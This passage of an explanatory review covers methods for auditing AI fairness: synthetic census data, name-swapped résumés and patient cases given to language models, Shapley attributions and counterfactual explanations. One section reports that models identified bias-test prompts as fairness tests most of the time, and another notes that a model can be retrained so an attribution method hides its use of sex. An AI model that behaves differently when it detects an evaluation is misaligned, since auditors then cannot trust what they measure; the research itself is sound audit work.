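An auditor who does receive complete records may not want to store them. In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Yuan and Wang (2025) propose that the auditor generate a synthetic table, delete the original and use the synthetic one for all future audits. The generation process uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the synthetic table.

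Their generator measures the mutual information between every pair of columns and keeps the strongest set of links that connects all the columns without forming a loop. With 14 columns, it keeps 13 of the 91 pairs. It adds noise to the counts for each column and each chosen pair, then draws artificial people from a model fitted to the noisy counts. A Gaussian copula instead uses the correlations between all pairs.

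Yuan and Wang tested five models on three datasets, using six fairness measures and 100 synthetic tables for each model. The average error was below 0.1 in every experiment, and they concluded that the synthetic data generally preserved the fairness properties of the real data. The last column below, added for comparison, shows the average error an auditor would make by reporting zero for every measure without looking at any data.

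| Dataset and model | Real gap in positive predictions | Synthetic gap | Average error, six measures | Average error if always reporting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, random forest | 0.193 | 0.011 | 0.078 | 0.092 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.083 | 0.097 |
| Adult, nearest neighbours | 0.172 | 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.111 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 0.131 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.087 |
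| Diabetes, random forest | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

The synthetic data did only slightly better than reporting zero disparity. Most of the real disparities were below 0.1, so an average error below 0.1 is weak evidence of accuracy.

Errors of this size can change a verdict. If an auditor tolerates gaps of up to 0.1, 12 of the 30 results fail on real data but all 30 pass on synthetic data, so the synthetic audit misses all 12 failures. Yuan and Wang let the auditor choose the tolerance, but the forest's gap of 19 percentage points on the real Adult data would exceed most reasonable limits, and it was about one point on the synthetic data.

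The paper reports larger errors for measures of how often a model's positive or negative predictions are correct, and notes that the generator has no information about the predictions of models the auditor will test later. Making the generator preserve the link between sex and the real outcome improved accuracy. This suggests that missing links cause much of the error, though it is hard to separate their effect from that of the added noise without a version that adds none.

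In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) argues that audits should publish a baseline beside every rate. In Tomar's experiments, an audit recommended one of several methods for reducing bias. Rerunning the audit with complete data and a different random sample changed the recommendation in 53.8 per cent of comparisons, more often than hiding protected attributes did (37.3 per cent).

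### Are small groups reproduced less faithfully?

A generator can match a whole population well and still misrepresent a small group within it. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues tested this in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), using nearly 490,000 US census-survey records with about ten times as many white people as Black people. For each group, they measured the share of synthetic records that would have to change for a pair of columns to match the real data, then averaged this over all pairs. The table shows some of their results, in per cent. MST keeps a tree of links, much like Yuan and Wang's generator, while AIM can represent more complex relationships.

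| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST, no privacy noise | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| AIM, no privacy noise | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| AIM, strong privacy | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| AIM, no noise, groups modelled separately | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| AIM, strong privacy, groups modelled separately | 2.6 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

All the generators reproduced Black people's records less faithfully, with or without privacy noise. Some of the difference arises because proportions estimated from fewer people are less precise. But when AIM modelled each group separately, its error for Black men fell from 12.0 to 3.0 per cent with the same number of records, so most of the original error must have come from fitting one model to everyone.

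Experiments on artificial data support this explanation. Andrey and colleagues made one group smaller, gave it more complex relationships between columns, or did both. Each change could make that group's synthetic records less accurate, and for several generators the two together were worse than either alone. A generator may include relationships that fit the majority and omit ones that matter only in the smaller group.

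They didn't audit a model with the synthetic records, so the results don't show whether such errors would make racial gaps look smaller or larger. Modelling the groups separately also helped much less under strong privacy, because the same amount of noise distorts a small group's counts more. An auditor who joins a bank's table to a census can't model the bank's customers separately by race, because the bank's table doesn't record race.

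## Names swapped in résumés and patient cases given to language models

Language models now screen job applicants and assess patients from ordinary text, which has no column for race or sex. An auditor running a flip test therefore usually changes the name on a résumé or patient case, leaves the rest alone and compares the model's answers. But a name is only a proxy for race or sex, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that it "rarely points to one clean attribute". The same name may suggest a social class as well as a race.

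The method comes from correspondence studies, in which researchers answer job advertisements with pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in the name, so the second applicant in each pair is a comparator like Mike. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarizes two of these studies. Bertrand and Mullainathan found in 2004 that employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with white-sounding names 50 per cent more often than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters found a gap of 1.6 points in 2022, after sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms.

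### Names that don't fit the rest of the record

A new name almost never makes a record impossible, but it can make one unlikely, because names correlate with schools, neighbourhoods, clubs and ways of writing. Suppose Jamal Washington's résumé lists a degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college. Changing the name to Greg Baker makes the résumé unusual, and changing it to Emily Walsh nearly breaks the domain rule that Morehouse graduates are men. If he had attended a large state university, all three names would be plausible. The same list of names can therefore produce on-manifold records for some résumés and off-manifold records for others.

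Patient cases have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) wrote six cases of acute pain and compared patients of other groups with a white man. One case was a sickle cell crisis, for which a white patient is unusual because sickle cell disease in the United States mostly affects Black people. They repeated part of their analysis without this case and reached the same conclusions. Other auditors could also repeat their analyses without records that suit one name much better than the other.

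### The mix of résumés changes the result

An audit can mislead even if every record in it is realistic. Suppose a Black-sounding name lowers the callback rate by 10 percentage points, except on résumés with an elite degree, where it has no effect. The average drop then depends on how common elite degrees are. If half the résumés in the test set have one, the audit will find an average drop of 5 points. If 20 per cent of real applicants have one, the correct figure is 8. If the auditor wants the average for Black applicants, and only 10 per cent of them have elite degrees, it is 9. Checking the records one at a time wouldn't reveal the error, because each could describe a real person.

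Political scientists have the same difficulty with conjoint experiments, surveys in which people choose between invented profiles with randomly combined characteristics. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) found that 88 per cent of the published studies it reviewed made every value of a characteristic equally likely. It also reanalysed an experiment in which 1,583 people each saw ten pairs of election candidates and chose one from each pair. Two-thirds of the Republican candidates in the experiment were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 Republicans then in Congress.

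| Profiles used for the average | Effect of being a woman on support for a congressional candidate |
|---|---|
| All values equally likely | −0.09 points |
| Characteristics of Republican legislators | −1.98 points |
| Characteristics of Democratic legislators | +5.69 points |

In the original experiment, voters for Congress seemed indifferent to a candidate's sex. With more realistic profiles, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. Researchers often exclude impossible profiles, such as doctors without a degree, but de la Cuesta and colleagues point out that this isn't enough, because some possible profiles, such as pro-choice Republicans, are much rarer in Congress than in the experiment.

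The last two figures are less certain than the first, because they come from simulated experiments based on a regression fitted to the original answers. When de la Cuesta and colleagues reweighted the original answers directly, for congressional and presidential candidates together, their estimates were similar to the simulated ones, but the 95 per cent intervals included zero for both parties.

The mix of profiles matters only if the effect of the name or sex depends on the rest of the profile. For presidential candidates it hardly did, and realistic profiles gave about the same result as the original ones. Some evidence on résumés is similar. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, JobFair, in which gender bias stayed largely the same when researchers modified the résumés. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) notes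 that the advantage of white-sounding names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study persisted on better résumés, though its size could still have changed. An auditor can check whether the effect varies by reporting it separately for each type of résumé.

An uneven mix can also produce a false effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether rewording the instructions changed how models treated Black applicants, and at first found a difference of −0.32. But the two groups of names were on different applications. Before the rewording, applications with Black names averaged 2.96, while those in the comparison group averaged 3.39. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to −0.01.

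### 24,024 pairs of résumés

Gao and colleagues modelled their audit on Kline, Rose and Walters's study. They created four pairs of fictitious applicants for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The applications were given one at a time to each of 14 language models, which output "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

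Across 24,024 pairs, the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 and only the Black applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 models released since then, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve newer models tested for sex bias favoured women.

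Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from the older generation and used only US postings and names. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports mixed findings from India. One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another found no significant effect from swapping names associated with gender, caste and region in interview transcripts.

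The gap is also a net figure, so many changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 per cent. With a gap of 3.01 points, it must have accepted only the Black applicant in about 2,180 pairs and only the white applicant in about 1,460. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race. Swapping one white-sounding name for another would show how often the model's answer changes when the name changes but the implied race does not.

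The schools and employers on these résumés suit each job's location and industry, but they don't differ by race the way they do among real applicants. The audit therefore measures the response to a name on this mix of résumés.

### Small changes in a summary

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, examined an earlier step in hiring, where a language model summarizes a résumé for someone to judge. They built 1,073 résumés from anonymized career histories and standard descriptions of job tasks, and gave each one names from eight combinations of race and sex. Four models produced 982,656 summaries, each meant to contain three factual sentences and one assessing the applicant's fit for the job.

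Changing the name had little effect on the factual sentences and more on the assessments, though large differences in the assessments were rare. Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score applicants from 1 to 10, based on either the résumé or parts of a summary written by the model Gemma. The last column shows how often the scores for two names on the same résumé fell on opposite sides of a cut-off at 6.

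| Scoring model and text | Résumés with scores at least 2 points apart | Pairs of names with different results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, assessment only | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma, résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma, assessment only | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma, whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

For example, if two of a résumé's eight versions reach the cut-off, 12 (2 × 6) of the 28 possible pairs have different results.

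Some groups did consistently better than others when the models scored the résumés directly. When the models scored only the assessments, the group differences became negligible, but individual results varied more. In an audit that compared only group averages, this change would look like an improvement, even though an applicant's result depended more on the name.

Much of this variation isn't specific to names. Nghiem and colleagues also ran each prompt twice without changing the name. In 72 to 88 per cent of the cases where a new name greatly changed the tone of the assessment, the tone also changed greatly between the two same-name runs. They suggest using repeat runs to find unreliable cases and send them to a person for review.

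### Patients in pain

Young and Matthews made repeat runs a central part of their audit. They asked models to act as physicians, rate a patient's pain from 0 to 10 and choose a treatment. The patients came from four racial groups and both sexes. Some prompts stated the race and sex, as in "a 38-year-old Black woman", and others gave only a name. The main study tested 17 models in 24 configurations on the six cases described above and 50 that a clinician wrote for an earlier dataset, Q-Pain.

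None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Six did under a less strict correction, all in favour of Black patients whose race was stated in the prompt. In the Q-Pain cases, tests ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings.

The results for opioids are weaker. In a smaller study of four models, Young and Matthews couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. In the Q-Pain cases, 9 of 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so another patient could be at most 5 percentage points more likely to get one.

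Other details in a record can completely hide the effect of a patient's race or sex. In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10, and two of the four models repeated that number every time, whatever the patient's race or sex. Young and Matthews therefore removed the ratings, although real notes often contain them. The revised cases are better for detecting bias in a model's judgement, but the originals may be closer to how a hospital would use the model.

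The choice of name also mattered. One model, Gemma 3 12B, rated the other groups' pain 0.133 points higher on average than that of a white man called Greg Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than that of one called Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the audit, the model would have seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower, but the result for Todd Walsh suggests that the difference is specific to one name.

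### Other signs of race

A name is only one way to signal a user's race to a model. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four, using 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice: giving the user a name, stating the user's race, adding an earlier conversation by a person of that race, and rewriting the request in African American English.

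The researchers measured how each cue changed a model's answers compared with the same request without any cue, then calculated how closely the changes matched across cues. Different lists of Black names had nearly the same effect, with a correlation of about 0.99. The effect of dialect had an average correlation of only 0.49 with the effects of the other cues. For 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, at least two cues had clearly opposite effects on which race got the more favourable answers.

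A name may also be too weak a signal of race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it answered "Black" for between 8.6 and 35.6 per cent of requests with Black names, depending on the list of names. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, the figure was 99.3 per cent. A model's guess doesn't necessarily show what influences its advice, but finding no effect of names doesn't rule out an effect of race when the rest of the text makes race clearer.

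More realistic cues make it harder to isolate the effect of a user's demographic group, because dialect also changes the grammar and vocabulary of a request, and an earlier conversation adds length and new topics. OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect affected its answers more than those of the other two models, so it may have been responding to writing style rather than race. The finding matters even if race isn't the cause, because people who write that way would still get different advice.

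### When the model can tell that it's a test

Résumés that are each realistic can be unrealistic as a set. Some audits ask a model to rank four applications that are identical except for the applicants' names, which employers don't receive in practice. Vohra and Ravikiran gave such sets to five current models, and every set ended in a tie. The models also tied every set in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. When asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time.

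Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also built sets of four applications of different quality. They rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list. The models ranked these candidates without ties and, in their own words, described only 2 per cent of the sets as fairness tests. When the question offered a list of possible purposes, however, they chose "fairness test" for 70 per cent of these sets and for 74 per cent of similar sets in which race didn't vary. An auditor who asked only the multiple-choice question would conclude that the models had recognised the test.

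Vohra and Ravikiran studied hiring, lending and medical triage, and fixed their main test in advance. An earlier audit of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them together. Vohra and Ravikiran didn't find this reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race they measured. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the earlier audit, but they couldn't rule it out for lending or triage.

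### A more realistic job

The instructions around a résumé can be unrealistic too. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with a simple hiring prompt that told the model not to discriminate. Differences in interview rates between Black and white applicants were close to zero. They then kept that warning but added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The gaps rose to as much as 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants.

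The effects were hard to predict. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gap disappeared when the models explained their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt also included a demand for high selectivity. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

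One possible explanation is that the added details move more applicants close to the cut-off, where a small change in score can change the result, as in Rotterdam. When a model accepts or rejects nearly everyone, few applicants may be near the cut-off. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the selective instruction, so Karvonen and Marks used an older Claude model for that test. An auditor should report the acceptance rate along with the gap.

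These results limit what an audit with a short prompt can show. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their findings may not hold for an employer that gives a model several pages about the company. Karvonen and Marks's prompts weren't fully realistic either, because they usually left out a detailed job description.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni network to each résumé. Several models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. This could reflect the colleges' reputations rather than race. Karvonen and Marks used separate examples to find a direction in the models' internal activity that distinguished Black from white people. They moved the activity along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups, using the same kind of projection that moves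 Latent Imitator's points to its boundary. This reduced the preference for Howard and Morehouse, which suggests that the models had been responding at least partly to race.

### Clean pairs or real résumés

An auditor who compared real résumés from Black and white applicants would keep names, schools and writing styles together as they occur in life. But Nghiem and colleagues point out that such résumés also differ in education, careers and skills, so the auditor couldn't easily tell what caused a difference in the results. If two résumés differ only in the name, the auditor can attribute a difference in the results to the name, but the comparison leaves out everything that usually comes with it.

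Nghiem and colleagues expect their artificial résumés to give a conservative estimate of bias, because real ones contain more signs of a person's background. That is plausible, but the extra detail could also give a model more relevant information and make the name matter less.

Some auditors have language models write the different versions. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) first generate a neutral résumé, then add signs of a characteristic such as age or disability. They acknowledge that adding these signs may accidentally change how qualified the applicant seems, and they instruct the model to preserve the qualifications. The instruction doesn't guarantee that the qualifications stay the same, so someone should compare them in both versions without knowing which group each represents.

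An auditor can also change the name and a related detail separately. Suppose a model gives these scores to four versions of a résumé.

| | Georgetown | Howard |
|---|---|---|
| White-sounding name | 70 | 73 |
| Black-sounding name | 71 | 74 |

Changing only the name raises the score by 1 point. Changing both the name and the college raises it by 4, which may be closer to the difference between two typical applicants. Comparing all four combinations of name and college shows that 3 of those points come from the college. If changing the name had raised the score by 1 point with Georgetown on the résumé and by 5 with Howard, the auditor would also need to know how many applicants attended each college.

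## When an unrealistic record is the better test

In the last résumé example, the auditor needed the two less likely combinations of name and college to find out whether the name or the college had changed the score. Even an impossible combination can be useful in the same way.

### Finding the column that mattered

When a realistic counterpart differs from the original record in several columns, the auditor has to change them one at a time to find out which one matters, and the intermediate records may be unrealistic. For example, turning a husband's record into a wife's requires changing both sex and relationship, and changing only one of them produces either a female husband or a male wife.

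These records can also reveal effects that cancel out. In the points model from the census example, a husband and a wife both get three points, so the realistic comparison finds no difference. But a female husband gets two points and a male wife gets four, which shows that the model subtracts a point for being female and adds one for being a wife. If everyone in the table were married, no realistic record would reveal this, but it could still matter in law as evidence of direct discrimination.

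Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, offer a way to defend such tests by distinguishing a person's real features from the values entered into the model. Anyone with access to the model can change the input for sex and leave the other inputs alone, even though nobody could change a man's sex without changing other parts of his life. On this view, a flip test is an experiment on a computer program, and its only causal assumption is that the program's inputs determine its output.

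The reply is that such an experiment can correctly detect a dependence on sex that affects nobody. In the loan example, Model C uses the sex column but approves every real applicant, so an auditor who wants to show harm still has to find someone whom C treats worse.

### Dividing the credit between race and postcode

Researchers have the same disagreement about Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The SHAP tool treats features as the team members and a prediction as the earnings. The method reveals a person's features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

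The dispute is about the features that are still hidden. The on-manifold version fills them in from people who match the features revealed so far, while the off-manifold version fills them in from everyone. (Many papers call these versions "observational" and "interventional".) If S is the set of revealed features, the two expected predictions are

on-manifold: E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

off-manifold: E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

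Suppose a lender approves everyone from one area and nobody else. Half the applicants are white and half are Black. 80 per cent of white applicants and 20 per cent of Black applicants live in the approved area. The expected chance of approval for an approved white applicant is as follows.

| Features revealed | On-manifold | Off-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Race | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Postcode | 1 | 1 |
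| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the on-manifold version, race adds 0.3 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average credit is 0.15. Postcode adds 0.5 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its credit is 0.35. In the off-manifold version, race gets 0 and postcode gets 0.5.

Janzing and colleagues consider crediting an unused feature a mistake. In their example, two columns always match and the model uses only one, like model B, which approved husbands and ignored sex. For an approved husband, the on-manifold version gives sex and relationship 0.25 each. It would give the same values for model A, which approved men and ignored relationship, so it can't show which column either model uses.

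In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues argue that two models that make the same decision for every real person should get the same explanation. If the other columns determine a person's sex, an engineer can replace the model's sex input with a calculation from those columns. The decisions for real people stay the same, but the off-manifold Shapley value for sex drops to zero.

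They demonstrated the problem by training a neural network to predict income from the Adult census data, then training it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the records. The off-manifold credit for sex was zero in the second version, while the on-manifold credits were similar in both. A company could use this technique to make a biased model look fair.

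A defender of the off-manifold version could answer that zero is the right figure for direct use and misleads only if an auditor takes it as proof of fairness. The remaining 1.5 per cent also matters, because in a table of 48,842 people it would mean about 730 changed predictions. Those affected may include people whose sex is hard to infer from the other columns, and the similar on-manifold credits would give little sign of the change.

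Experiments haven't settled the dispute, partly because each side chose a standard that suits its method. Janzing and colleagues tested linear models and defined the correct credit as a feature's coefficient times its value's distance from the average, which is the off-manifold value. Frye and colleagues created artificial outliers in which five of 20 features didn't fit the other 15, and counted an explanation as correct if those five got the most credit. Off-manifold explanations failed in a quarter of cases with little noise and in two-thirds with the most noise. But an outlier detector flags values that don't belong together, and the off-manifold method creates such combinations by mixing records, so the result may not carry over to a lender's model.

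In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between on-manifold and off-manifold credit depends on the purpose. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by credit and replaced up to ten, in that order, with their average values. Predicted risk fell much faster with the off-manifold ranking than with the on-manifold one. This was to some extent inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's off-manifold credit is exactly how much the score changes when that feature moves to its average.

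Their other experiment used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and an artificial drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model tended to pick only some genes from each correlated group. On-manifold credit also went to the other genes in each group, so it identified more of the 40. But a different kind of regression, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with off-manifold credit. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the on-manifold calculation took six hours.

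Chen and colleagues also found that on-manifold values gave body mass index credit in a model that didn't have it as an input. They suggest that auditors could use this to detect reliance on a sensitive feature that an engineer has removed, though simpler checks for correlation can also find proxies. In the lending example, race gets 0.15 for every white applicant and −0.15 for every Black applicant, whatever the decision. The difference, 0.3, is half the gap between the approval rates of 80 and 20 per cent, which an auditor could have compared without calculating any Shapley values.

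*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) divides a feature's total effect into a direct and an indirect part. Race gets 0.15, all of it indirect, if it affects where applicants live, and zero if some other factor affects both race and postcode. This method is more informative than either original version, but the auditor must know which case applies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still described the choice between the two versions as controversial in 2026.

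### When an explanation describes the generator

A similar problem affects the explanations that lenders give to applicants they refuse. Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $40,000 and ignores savings. An applicant earns $36,000 and has $2,000 in savings. A generator trained on real records suggests a realistic alternative with an income of $42,000 and savings of $9,000, and the lender's model approves it. The applicant may conclude that they need to save another $7,000, but that change comes from the generator's training data, not the lender's rule. An auditor could discover this by resetting the savings to $2,000 and seeing that the model still approves the record, even if few people who earn $42,000 have so little saved.

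In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) call an explanation plausible if it resembles real people who got the desired result, and faithful if it resembles what the model has learned about that result. To measure faithfulness, they start with random records and change them in small, slightly random steps that tend to raise the model's score for the result. They then average the distances between the explanation and the resulting records.

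The table shows some of Altmeyer and colleagues' results for California house-price data. "Smallest change" searches for the nearest record that gets the desired result, and "generator" also uses a separate model to keep the record realistic. ECCCo, their own method, searches for a nearby record that the model scores highly and classifies with little uncertainty. They tested ordinary neural networks and networks also trained to generate realistic records. Lower distances are better.

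| Networks and method | Distance from real records | Distance from the model's records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, smallest change | 1.13 | 4.04 |
| Ordinary, generator | 0.58 | 3.96 |
| Ordinary, ECCCo | 1.94 | 3.69 |
| Also generate records, smallest change | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| Also generate records, generator | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Also generate records, ECCCo | 0.69 | 1.40 |

With the ordinary networks, the generator halved the explanations' distance from real records but reduced their distance from the model's records by only 2 per cent, so they looked much more realistic without describing the model much better. With the other networks, the generator's explanations were both plausible and faithful, so an auditor wouldn't have to choose between the two.

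ECCCo's advantage on the ordinary networks is also small. Its records were 9 per cent closer to the model's records than those made with the smallest change, but 72 per cent further from real ones. The first measure also favours ECCCo, because the model's records, like ECCCo's, come from a search for high scores. The realistic suggestion may be more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to do next, as long as someone checks which of its changes the model requires.

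### Rules that remove real people

An off-manifold record may describe a real person if the rule that excludes it is wrong. Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, infer rules from a dataset, add some by hand, and require every altered record to obey them. On the Adult data, every record from the popular tool DiCE broke at least one rule, as did every properly formatted record from four other methods, two of which use generators to keep records realistic.

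But a record that breaks a rule can still be possible. In an example about New York apartments, Asael and colleagues use a rule that a condo with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another can't have less floor space. The data contain a three-bedroom condo of only 704 square feet, so every one-bedroom, one-bathroom condo larger than that counts as unrealistic, which would include many ordinary apartments.

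In *Rule-adhering synthetic data*, Platzer and Krchova (2022) list several apparent rules of the Adult data, including that husbands are male and wives are female. They note that four of the 48,842 records break this rule, but enforce it anyway to demonstrate their method. An example constraint in *CuTS* (2023), another tool for synthetic data, requires everyone who is a wife or widowed to be female. This constraint may only be meant to show how the tool works, but it would remove every widower.

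Platzer and Krchova trained a generator on 2,000 of the records and produced 100,000 artificial ones. At the original rate of exceptions, the artificial table would contain about eight. The generator produced about 60 without the rule, about three with a penalty for breaking the rule during training, and none when they set the probability of exceptions to zero. They say that the table with no exceptions lets users infer with much greater confidence that the rules are valid. If a rule is false, users will be more confident in it than the original data justify.

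The original data had already been through a similar process. *Retiring Adult* (2021) traces them to the 1994 Annual Social and Economic Supplement of the Current Population Survey, a US household survey. *Changes to the Household Relationship Data in the Current Population Survey* (Ortman, 2017) reports that, until 2010, the Census Bureau changed the recorded sex of one partner when a couple reported being same-sex spouses. A rule inferred from the 1994 data therefore partly reflects the Bureau's editing. The Adult table doesn't show how many of its husbands and wives had their records changed this way.

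The four exceptions may be mistakes. A female husband could also be a transgender man whose sex the survey recorded as female. The exceptions aren't necessarily same-sex spouses, because the editing should have changed those records too. A woman married to another woman might also appear as a wife, which wouldn't look inconsistent in a table with one row per person.

The survey now treats same-sex spouses differently.

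| Survey year | How the data show a couple who report being same-sex spouses |
|---|---|
| Before 2010 | Opposite-sex married couple, with one partner's sex changed |
| From 2010 | Same-sex unmarried partners |
| From 2019 | Same-sex married couple |

The American Community Survey, a larger census survey, began keeping these couples as married in its public files in 2013, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Same-Sex Married Couples Edit Change in 2013 ACS PUMS Files*. In *Updates to Collection and Editing of Household Relationship Measures*, Kreider and Gurrentz (2019) estimate that there were 471,000 same-sex married households in 2018, or about 942,000 spouses in a category that the 1994 files were designed not to contain.

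The new categories also change what a flip test does. The survey asks whether someone is the householder's same-sex or opposite-sex spouse. If an auditor changes a husband's sex to female, his row still looks valid, but "opposite-sex spouse" now contradicts his wife's row. The auditor could change the category to "same-sex spouse", which makes the counterpart a woman with a wife, or change the wife's sex to male, which makes the counterpart a woman with a husband. Both are realistic, but the first also changes whether the person is in a same-sex marriage.

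### Rare people and recording errors

People with unusual combinations of features may be especially exposed to a model's mistakes. If a model is wrong about all four exceptions in the Adult table, its accuracy falls by less than 0.01 percentage points, so neither training nor an ordinary accuracy test gives an engineer much reason to correct those mistakes. Although extrapolation is a good reason to distrust a test on someone who can't exist, it is also a good reason to test the model on unusual people who could.

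But many rare records are errors. Ortman gives an example with 56 million opposite-sex and 400,000 same-sex married couples. If 0.5 per cent of the opposite-sex couples report the wrong sex for one spouse, they add 280,000 false cases to the same-sex group. About 41 per cent of the couples recorded as same-sex would be mistakes. An auditor who treated every such record as a real same-sex couple would partly be measuring the model's response to recording errors.

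Deleting or correcting the records can also go wrong. When a couple's answers contradict each other, the Census Bureau now classifies the couple at random, with a 70 per cent chance of opposite-sex and a 30 per cent chance of same-sex. Kreider and Gurrentz explain that these proportions come from a test in which the Bureau used first names to infer each person's sex.

Suppose 100 couples give contradictory answers and 30 of them really are same-sex. On average, the random assignment would record 21 of those 30 as opposite-sex and 21 of the other 70 as same-sex. The totals would be right, but 42 couples would be in the wrong category. An auditor could instead keep uncertain records in a separate group, report the model's results for them, and check some against the original forms.

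### Applicants who arrive after training

A record that is unrealistic when a model is trained may become realistic later. In the earlier postcode example, 2 per cent of residents were Black, so flipping a white applicant's race gave a record about one-fiftieth as common as the original. An auditor who excluded records less than one-fortieth as common as the original would leave these flips out. If 20 per cent of residents were Black a few years later, the flipped record would be a quarter as common as the original. Any penalty the model gave Black applicants in that postcode would have existed at the time of the audit, but would affect ten times as many people per thousand applicants after the change.

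This doesn't justify every impossible record, since no change in the population will produce a parent who has never had a child. An auditor who expects a particular change, such as a new marriage law or a lender entering a new city, can build test records for it and say what would make them realistic. The auditor can also repeat the test on current applicants, but by then some people may already have received unfair decisions.

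In *Prediction Sensitivity*, Maughan, Ngong and Near propose checking each decision as the model makes it, including decisions about people unlike those in the training data. Their method doesn't create a counterpart.

1. Train a second neural network to predict the protected attribute from a person's record.
2. For each new applicant, calculate how steeply the second network's output changes with each column.
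3. Do the same for the model that makes the decision.
4. Ignore whether the changes are positive or negative, multiply the two numbers for each column, and add up the results.

If A is the second network and F is the model under test, the prediction sensitivity of a record x is

|∇A(x)| · |∇F(x)|.

Suppose the slopes for sex, relationship and income are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.05 in the second network, and 0, 0.5 and 0.8 in the model under test. The total is the sum of the products, 0 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24. The model doesn't use sex, so a flip test would find nothing, but most of the total comes from relationship, a proxy for sex. If an applicant's total is much higher than usual, the system raises an alarm, and a person or a default rule can make the decision instead.

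The protected attribute is needed to train the second network but not to check new applicants. The method requires access to the model's internals, so journalists usually couldn't use it. It may also give false alarms, because the second network learns correlations that aren't causal. Because the method ignores signs, two proxies whose effects cancel out still add to the total.

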